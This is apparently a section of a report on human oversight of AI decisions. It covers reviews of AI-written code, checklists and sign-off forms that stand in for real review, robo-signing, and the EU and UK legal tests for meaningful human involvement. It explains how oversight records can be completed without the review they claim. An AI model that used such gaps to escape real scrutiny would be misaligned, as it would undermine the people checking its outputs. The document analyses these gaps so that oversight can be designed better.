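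Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests that a person wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, and that projects accepted them faster than purely human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Both can be true if much AI-written code gets no discussion but takes longer to settle once a discussion starts. The extra rounds could come from more careful reviewers or from worse code.

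Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents, 55% had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Reviewers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also complained of pressure to be productive and of authors who took too little responsibility for code that AI had written for them.

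Believing that AI wrote a piece of code may make people look at it for longer without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled sections for longer, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements showed no closer inspection. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the reviewers found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

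AI help can also draw reviewers towards minor problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. With these reviews, the developers found more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save any time.

To test whether reviewers were letting more bad code through, He and colleagues checked whether more bug fixes followed AI-labelled changes at the company where the load on each reviewer had doubled. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that these authors were simply busier. After adjusting for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which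 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues call the result only suggestive because they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' accepted pull requests were less likely than people's to contain changes that later proved to have introduced a bug. Agents may get easier tasks, and a bug counts only once somebody has found it. If the difference is real, reviewers may be filtering agents' work well, or the agents may make fewer mistakes in the first place. The distinction matters to a company considering dropping human review, but bug counts in accepted code cannot show which explanation is right, because they leave out the faults that reviewers caught.

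## Mandatory documentation: how the record comes to replace the review

One response to the missing reviews that Duma and colleagues found on GitHub would be to require a record for every change. A company might make reviewers tick a box, give a reason or sign a statement before AI-written code can go ahead. Some laws also require records of human oversight. Such rules may make people review more carefully, but they may also produce symbolic compliance, in which people use documents and procedures to meet a requirement in form without achieving its intended effect.

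Some critics go further and argue that required documentation can leave oversight weaker than before. Their argument has five premises:

1. The record is cheaper to produce than the review.
2. Managers and auditors see the record but not the review.
3. People are rewarded for complete records.
4. Time spent on the record is taken from reviewing.
5. A complete record makes everyone else less careful.

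The first three premises explain how a company can end up with complete files and no more reviewing than before. For oversight to get worse, the paperwork must also take time away from reviewing or make other people less careful, and those two claims have the least evidence.

### Testing the premises

Ticking a box takes less time than reviewing a case. Suppose a reviewer has 50 cases in an eight-hour day, and each needs ten minutes of reading and half a minute of recording. That adds up to 525 minutes, 45 more than the day allows, but the recording alone takes only 25. If the manager counts records, the reviewer will probably make up the shortfall by reading less. Writing a reason used to take more effort than ticking a box, but a language model can now draft a plausible one in seconds. Completing the record will therefore be easier than doing the review, unless the record is hard to complete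 without doing the work.

Managers often see only the record, partly by choice. Uber's managers had video of the operators in their test vehicles and rarely watched it. Records are easy to produce and check, so auditors also tend to rely on them. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, followed the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government. Power observed that auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were meant to control. Such an auditor would check whether a company has a sign-off procedure and whether the forms are complete, but might never look at a case.

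Organisations sometimes openly reward complete records. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) examines a card, commonly called a "Take 5", that workers in construction, mining and other industries fill in before starting a task. They answer yes-or-no questions about hazards and precautions, sign the card and hand it in. Some companies hold prize draws from the completed cards. Investigators may also consult the cards after an accident as evidence of whether workers paid attention to safety. A worker therefore benefits from handing in a card whether or not they looked for hazards. Many will look anyway because they don't want to get hurt, but a reviewer of loan applications has no such personal stake in finding a mistake.

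The claim that record-keeping takes time from reviewing applies mainly to long forms. It conflicts with the claim that records are quick to make, since a record that takes one second can't take much time from reviewing. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American physicians and found that they spent 49% of their time on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. This shows how large the burden can become, but much of the computer work, such as reading test results, was part of looking after patients. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) reports that safety professionals concentrate on administrative and social tasks and often cannot state an objective for what they do. They don't carry out the dangerous work themselves, so the finding is weak evidence of how much time paperwork takes from a reviewer.

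A completed form may also make other people less careful. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. They point out that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. A sign-off that the reviewer would have given anyway could not have revealed danger, but the people who receive it may still find it reassuring.

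A signed form can make later reviewers less careful, and this can outweigh a real improvement in the review it documents. In an invented example, a first reviewer catches 70% of bad cases and a second catches half of the rest, so together they catch 85%. The company then makes the first reviewer sign a form. If the signature reassures the second reviewer so much that they catch only 20% of what remains, the total falls to 76%. The form would have to raise the first reviewer's detection rate to about 81% to make up for the loss.

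It is unclear how often this happens. Rae and Alexander studied four major accidents, chosen because existing accounts gave beliefs about safety an important role, so their cases show that false assurance occurs but not how common it is. A direct test would give second reviewers the same flawed cases, some with a colleague's sign-off and some without, and compare how many flaws they caught. The Greek teachers who stayed too close to a proposed grade provide a hint, but all of them saw a proposal, so there was no comparison group.

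*Should We Cut the Cards?* compared work at a large construction project during periods when managers enforced the cards, made them optional or banned them. The researchers found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more alert, taught them about hazards or helped the organisation manage those hazards. Some workers thought the cards helped, but only other people or at other times. The trial took place at one project and relied on interviews and observation, although the researchers also drew on fieldwork at other Australian sites. It is better evidence that a required record can be useless than that it does harm.

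### Why organisations keep procedures that do little

Managers often keep forms that achieve nothing, and Meyer and Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, funders and the public see them as signs of a properly run organisation. Following every formal rule would get in the way of the work, so organisations let the work depart from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations avoid inspecting the work closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. A company can therefore have an AI oversight committee, a written policy and a complete set of forms, without anyone having lied, while its programmers go on approving changes as they did before.

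Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how such structures can change what the law requires in practice. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman studied American employers after civil rights laws banned discrimination without making clear what employers had to do about it. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and written policies to show compliance. Edelman's later work with colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus helped set the standard that courts applied to them. The same could happen with human review of AI if regulators cannot say what effective review is and companies offer signed forms as proof of it. Edelman did not think symbolic structures were always ineffective, though, because the staff of an equal opportunity office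 may start to press for real changes.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, make a similar argument about workplace accidents. They distinguish activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to measure, so evidence of the activities takes its place. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes a definition of "safety clutter" as procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. Even so, Rae and Provan think an organisation may need some of this activity, because it could not otherwise convince outsiders that it was doing enough and might have to stop operating.

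A company that drops a useless form may therefore lose a customer or a licence, even if its reviewing improves. These theories explain why an empty procedure can survive, but not how to tell whether a particular procedure is empty. Finding out requires comparing the record with the work or its results, as researchers have done in surgery.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team is supposed to go through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, discussing expected blood loss and counting the sponges. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). After the hospitals introduced it,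 deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Thousands of hospitals then adopted the checklist.

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and after the checklist's introduction, using more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Reported use was 92% in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that. The risk of death within 30 days or before leaving hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

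This null result rules out a benefit as large as the one in the original eight hospitals, but not a smaller one. The odds of death after introduction were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. If the observed difference were real, it would amount to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the second period. The result also does not suggest that mandatory documentation made surgery more dangerous overall.

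The high reported use could conceal a lot of poor use, since hospitals usually relied on a coordinator, often an operating room nurse, to report whether the team had completed the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote to accompany the study. Other critics blamed a lack of training. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals had used a special intervention or educational programme, so this explanation would hold only if the training was the wrong kind or too brief. Urbach and colleagues also suggest that staff in the earlier studies may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching them.

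The Canadian publisher Longwoods carried a response by checklist advocates who objected to the Ontario study's method and feared the study would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist.

### What the record showed and what the cameras showed

Nobody filmed the Ontario operations, but Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, have since compared checklist records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. A nurse ticked off the 28 items of the local checklist on a computer. Teams completed an average of 89% of the items according to these records, and 47% according to the video.

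Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Nurses recorded a sterile surgical field in 40 operations, and although nobody mentioned it aloud in any of them, the field was very probably sterile. Teams also counted instruments and sponges in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the final check. The ticks for these items may therefore be accurate about the patient's care even though the team didn't carry out the checks as the checklist required.

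Other items serve their purpose only if someone says them aloud. The team is supposed to discuss the risk of heavy bleeding, for example, so that everyone is ready for it. Nurses ticked this item in 31 operations, but somebody mentioned it in only two. They recorded that team members had introduced themselves in 43 operations, but the video shows this in only three. The records show a final check in 42 operations, and the video shows one in 36. Some records understated what the team had done. Teams confirmed the patient's identity before anaesthesia in all 45 operations, but the records show this for only 39.

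Before this comparison, the hospital relied on the records to know how its teams used the checklist. A health ministry that received the Copenhagen records would have believed that teams were completing nearly nine in ten checklist items. The study covers one operating room, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

The result also depends on which feature of the record an auditor counts. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* describes a hospital where the mandatory form was in the patient's chart in 93% of cases, but staff had filled it in completely in only 22%. An auditor could find these gaps by reading the forms, but could not have found the false ticks in Copenhagen that way.

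Teams that complete the checklist seem to have better results, but it is hard to say why. At a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed it for 39% of operations, the odds of death fell only among patients with a complete checklist. Urbach and colleagues give those odds as 0.23 times the earlier level, while *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* gives 0.44, probably because the second figure allows for differences between patients. Teams may skip parts of a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this sort of selection explains much of the apparent harm from incomplete checklists.

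Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarises a study of 591 operations that distinguished between simply going through the checklist items and completing them purposefully. Purposeful completion was lower in operations with delays (77.1%) than in those without (80.5%), but simple completion, the kind of figure a manager would normally see, was about 96% in both. The three-point gap is small, and teams having a bad day may be both slower and less thorough.

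### Programmes that reduced deaths

Hospitals in South Carolina had better results than those in Ontario. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), a study led by Haynes, compared 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme with 44 that did not. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the first group and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the second, a difference of 22% between the groups. Death rates in both groups had followed similar trends before the programme began.

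Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists do not reduce deaths if teams treat them as "just ticking a box". The South Carolina result fits this view, but the hospitals chose whether to take part and only some finished. Those that finished may also have had managers who were improving other things.

Haugen and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem with a randomised trial, which introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Overall deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been due to chance. Training does not guarantee success either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell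 by about half, but deaths stayed at around 1%.

Together, these studies suggest that the checklist helps when teams use it to talk to each other, and that a reporting requirement alone does not make them do so. The evidence for the second point is weaker, because Ontario differed from the successful programmes in many ways and nobody measured how its teams used the checklist.

### Ten thousand signatures a month

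The surgical records were inaccurate, but the teams usually did at least part of the work. In the American mortgage industry, people signed documents after almost no review.

In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. It usually submits an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge that the borrower owes the money. Foreclosures and affidavits multiplied after the housing market collapsed in 2007. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, told borrowers' lawyers under oath that he signed as many as 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month. In a month of 21 eight-hour days, that leaves about one minute for each. Stephan had not read the affidavits through and had no first-hand knowledge of much of what he swore to. He also did not sign in front of a notary,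 although a notary's stamp on each affidavit certified that he had.

The press called this "robo-signing", and it also happened at companies other than GMAC. At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, employees signed other people's names. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, went to prison after pleading guilty in 2012 to a scheme that the US Department of Justice said had produced more than a million fraudulently signed documents. The same year, the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a $25 billion settlement over robo-signing and other abuses.

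The first three premises of the argument fit this case well. Signing took far less effort than checking a loan file, judges saw only the affidavit, and employees had to keep up with the volume. The case also gives some support to the claim that a complete record makes other people less vigilant, since courts had accepted such affidavits for years. But many borrowers did not contest their cases, so judges had little reason to question any affidavit, however carefully prepared.

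GMAC called the problem procedural and said it had found no wrongful foreclosures. Most of the borrowers probably did owe the money. But the affidavit existed to protect the minority whose payments the lender had recorded wrongly or whose loan belonged to somebody else, and it gave them no protection when the signer hadn't read it.

### When the signer takes the blame

A signature also determines whom people blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person in an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, even if they had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, summarises the idea by saying that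 the moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

A required sign-off makes it easy to put someone in this position. If the algorithm put a Polish job seeker in the wrong category, the file would still show that an advisor had handled the case, even where a manager had forbidden advisors to change the category. An employer that wants protection from blame has little reason to give the signer more time or power, because the signature already provides that protection. *Should We Cut the Cards?* similarly concludes that the cards leave an auditable trail that can later deflect blame.

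After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea explains part of this outcome, since Uber shared responsibility for the crash. But the operator had real control, because somebody watching the road would probably have had time to react. The idea fits better where even an attentive reviewer could not have seen the problem, as when a programmer approves a command that runs a file they cannot see.

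Blame can also lead reviewers to protect themselves instead of the people affected. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for every approval may object to too many sound cases, or write vague reasons that are hard to hold against them. Either response could make the file look more thorough without improving the decisions.

### What documentation does well

Records make it possible to reconstruct what happened. Investigators traced the overdose at UCSF through the records of the order, the alerts and the barcode scans. Paperwork also exposed robo-signing. Lawyers could question Stephan because his name was on the affidavits, and the number of documents under a single name suggested that nobody had read them. If lenders had foreclosed without affidavits, there would have been no false statement to expose and no obvious person to question.

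Requiring a named signer also keeps reviewers from leaving the job to each other. If five people may review a change and none has to sign, each can reasonably assume that another has looked. Assigning the decision to one person solves this, provided that person has the time and authority to make it. The remedy for an unfair crumple zone may therefore be to keep the signature and either give signers more control or have the manager who sets the workload sign as well.

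People may also be more careful if they expect somebody to compare their statement with the facts. Lorraine Brown's prison sentence gives anyone who signs documents for a living a reason not to sign falsely. But the threat of punishment depends on the chance of discovery, and the scheme at DocX ran for about six years. A false tick carries hardly any risk when nobody compares the records with the work.

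Documentation can prompt thought. A surgical team that stops to discuss blood loss may realise that no blood is ready, and a reviewer who tries to explain an approval may find that they cannot. This benefit comes from stopping to consider the question, so it is lost when people complete the form afterwards or from memory. Even filling in a log at the right time is not always enough, since Bainbridge's plant operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

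### One form written two ways

Like the two reviewers' identical approval logs, a tick next to "I have read the file" is very weak evidence of a review, because someone who never opened the file can tick the box just as easily. A correct answer to a question about the file is better evidence, because someone who hasn't opened it is much less likely to give one.

The table shows two versions of a form for a loan officer who has to confirm or reverse an AI system's recommendation to reject an application.

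| Version that only asserts the review | Version that requires some of it |
|---|---|
| ☐ I have read the application and the supporting documents. | Average monthly income in the last three bank statements: ____ |
| ☐ I have considered the system's recommendation. | The system's main reason for rejection: ____ Document and page that best support or contradict it: ____ |
| ☐ I have taken all relevant circumstances into account. | One fact in the file that counts in the applicant's favour: ____ |
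| ☐ I agree with the recommendation. | My decision: ____ A change in the facts that would have reversed it: ____ |
| | Anything I was unable to check: ____ |
| Name and date: ____ | Name and date: ____ |

An officer can complete the left-hand version without opening the file, and every completed copy looks the same. The answers in the right-hand version differ from one applicant to the next, and a second person can compare them with the documents. If officers who read the bank statements get the income right 95% of the time, and those who guess get it right 2.5% of the time, then those who read them are 38 times as likely to answer correctly. The last question also limits what the signature covers, so an officer who could not verify an employer's letter does not appear to have vouched for it.

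The income question loses its value if the AI system displays the figure next to the form, because the officer can then copy it. If the officer can use a language model to fill in the answers, even a detailed explanation shows only that somebody gave the file to the model. A company could ask about something that the system does not summarise, or ask the officer to explain a few decisions in person. Changing the questions periodically would also make it harder to reuse prepared answers.

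Correct answers still do not prove good judgement. An officer may find the right income and miss that the system has mistaken the applicant for somebody with the same name. People may also learn to look only at the parts of the file that the form covers, which would make them worse at noticing anything else.

The right-hand version also takes longer. If it takes four minutes and an officer has 50 applications a day, the form uses 200 minutes of an eight-hour day, which leaves 5.6 minutes per application for everything else. Some of the four minutes replaces reading the officer would have done anyway. But if the company keeps the old quota, officers have the same reason as before to save time on whatever the form does not cover.

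## What laws and AI companies' own rules accept as human review

A completed form can also affect which legal rules apply to the loan officer's decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of credit typically does. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but an organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person contest the decision and ask for human intervention.

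A lender can avoid these duties by showing that a person took a real part in the decision. It therefore has a reason to employ a reviewer even if it doesn't expect the reviewer to change any decisions.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

EU data protection regulators tried to close this gap in guidelines they first adopted in 2017. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, likewise treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human intervention.

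To pass this test, a lender could produce the officer's job description, training records and proof of access to the applicant's documents. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. All of this is evidence of causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective reviewer. Decisions that officers reversed would be stronger evidence, because they show officers using their authority. The test does not require the lender to show what share of wrong recommendations the officer catches.

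Dutch judges applied the test to Uber in April 2023. Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated wanted to know how it had reached those decisions, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed them. It had told a lower court that two members of its risk team had to agree before it deactivated a driver for fraud. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the appeal court found that these reviews were only a symbolic act. It also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that would help explain the decisions.

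Summaries of the ruling disagree. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which is the opposite of Eurofound's account. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had wrongly rejected requests for information from three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown a wrongful rejection. It also concludes that human intervention cannot be a symbolic act, which agrees with Eurofound.

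If that reading is right, a company cannot rely on the number of people who approved a decision. It would have to show who they were, what they knew about the driver's case and whether they could have decided differently. A company could prove all of this about its procedure without knowing how often its reviewers deactivate an honest driver.

### When the score decides

Later that year, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a case in which one company produced a score and a person at another company made the final decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

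Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, so the difficult question was whether a score could be a decision. The court held that it can be, if a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could be a gap in people's protection, because the bank that made the decision might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

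The court relied on the German judges' description of what banks did. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even if people at the bank were involved. Outcomes therefore mattered more than whether a loan officer was present. To show that its officers do more than follow the score, a bank would need cases where they went against it because of something in the applicant's file.

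The judgment does not specify how often a bank must follow a score before it counts as drawing "strongly" on it, and that rate alone would be ambiguous. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the tool was good or that officers had stopped judging for themselves.

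Given this uncertainty, EDPS recommends presuming that a system is deciding by itself if people rely heavily on its recommendations, and supervising it accordingly. Police in Durham, England, used an algorithm to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the algorithm. Under this presumption, the police force should check the algorithm as carefully as if no officer were involved.

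### The EU AI Act

The GDPR mostly uses human involvement to determine whether a set of rights applies. The EU AI Act requires human oversight for every AI system it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

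Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs the system generates, normally for at least six months.

To show compliance, a provider could produce its technical documentation, stop and override functions, and instructions for use, and a deployer could produce training records and the names of the people it assigned to oversight. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires companies to measure their detection rate. While the Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for such a requirement.

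Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to print a warning. They argue that a provider should have to check whether its measures work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. This reading demands more than the clause's wording suggests, but it has support from psychology. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, so a reviewer who knows about the bias can still follow a wrong answer.

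The division of duties also poorly matches the causes of the problem. A provider can improve the screen that shows a recommendation, but the deployer decides how many recommendations each person must review in a day. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly still have a duty to address the causes they control, because "necessary" training and support should depend on the risks that Article 14 names.

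Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong decision rarely shows that the reviewer was biased, since careful people also make mistakes. Researchers usually establish automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and re-enacting a company's review process in this way would take a lot of time and money. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine what the company told its reviewers or look for suspiciously quick decisions in the logs.

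Courts may also lack a correct answer to compare the reviewer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system's provider says that any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's figure. An expert could not easily say whether a reviewer who approved this result had missed an error.

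A company worried about the clause may also make its reviewers so wary of the AI that they reject good recommendations. Those mistakes would hurt the deployer and could also hurt the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred to risk some human error over letting power shift to AI systems. To prevent both too much and too little trust in AI, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias.

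The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *EU AI Act human oversight* says that having a second person countersign the first person's decision does not satisfy this rule. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule. The system's logs must also record who verified the identification.

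Two people could catch many more false matches than one if they judge separately, but the log would contain two names whether or not they did. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. If the second person just trusts the first, 20% do. Even when they judge separately, two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake. If the second person confirms half of the false matches that the first has confirmed, 10% get through.

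None of these duties for high-risk systems applied yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, shortly before many of the duties were due to take effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, a European employer that uses AI to rank job applicants has to consider Article 22 of the GDPR but not Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

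### The United Kingdom's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as more permissive. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement, although restrictions remain where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

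UK statute now includes the test of meaningful human involvement, which EU regulators had put in guidelines. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

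According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers have to show that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. Someone who only hears complaints from rejected applicants would therefore not make the original rejection a human decision, though they might provide the human intervention that the safeguards require.

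The new rules give employers less reason to invent a human reviewer, because most automated decisions are now lawful without one. Employers still have some reason to do so, because they avoid the duties that come with automated decisions if they can claim meaningful human involvement.

Many employers do not seem to meet the standard. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The March 2026 guidance was a draft for consultation, and the ICO must also produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

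### A regulator's checklist that includes detection

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises EU institutions, and its 2025 briefing on human oversight offers advice rather than an interpretation of the law. Under its definitions, oversight is meaningful if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible benefit such as preventing harm. Oversight could fail to meet either definition even if the reviewer had every formal power.

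The briefing gives two examples of why formal powers are not enough. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In an experiment, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and reviewers with such priorities do little for applicants even if they have the authority to override a system.

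In May 2026, the EDPS turned the briefing into a list of questions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The questions cover many matters that the laws leave open, including a maximum workload for each shift and the power to halt a system without fear of reprisal. Other questions are whether the organisation has performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate, and whether it regularly introduces artificial anomalies and records how accurately and quickly people respond.

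A completed checklist could therefore include direct evidence that reviewers detect errors, unlike a file that satisfies only the GDPR's test of authority and competence. But error detection rate is only one example of an indicator. Override frequency is another, and an institution that counted only overrides could tick the same box without learning whether its reviewers had overridden the right cases. The checklist is also a voluntary self-assessment, and EDPS says it is not designed as a formal test of compliance. The law firm DLA Piper considers it useful for companies too.

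One item is whether the organisation periodically tests people's decisions without the system's help. This addresses a weakness in rules that require a competent reviewer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the necessary skills through practice, and that AI now does the work that used to give them that practice. This applies Bainbridge's point about plant operators to the law. A training certificate from a reviewer's first week may still satisfy an auditor long after the reviewer has lost the skill.

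### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Some critics think better definitions of oversight would not solve the main problem. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies require. The second, which follows from the first, is that promising a human check makes it acceptable for a government to use an algorithm that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair. Officials and the public feel safer than they should, and the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

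In an invented example, an algorithm decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 1,000 wrong, while caseworkers without it would get 500 wrong. The agency promises that caseworkers will review every result. If they never reverse a correct result, catching 80% of the errors would leave 200, but catching only 20% would leave 800, and claimants would be worse off than before. The case for buying the algorithm therefore depends on whether caseworkers catch more than half of its errors, and a rule that only requires a caseworker to review the results does not require anyone to check this.

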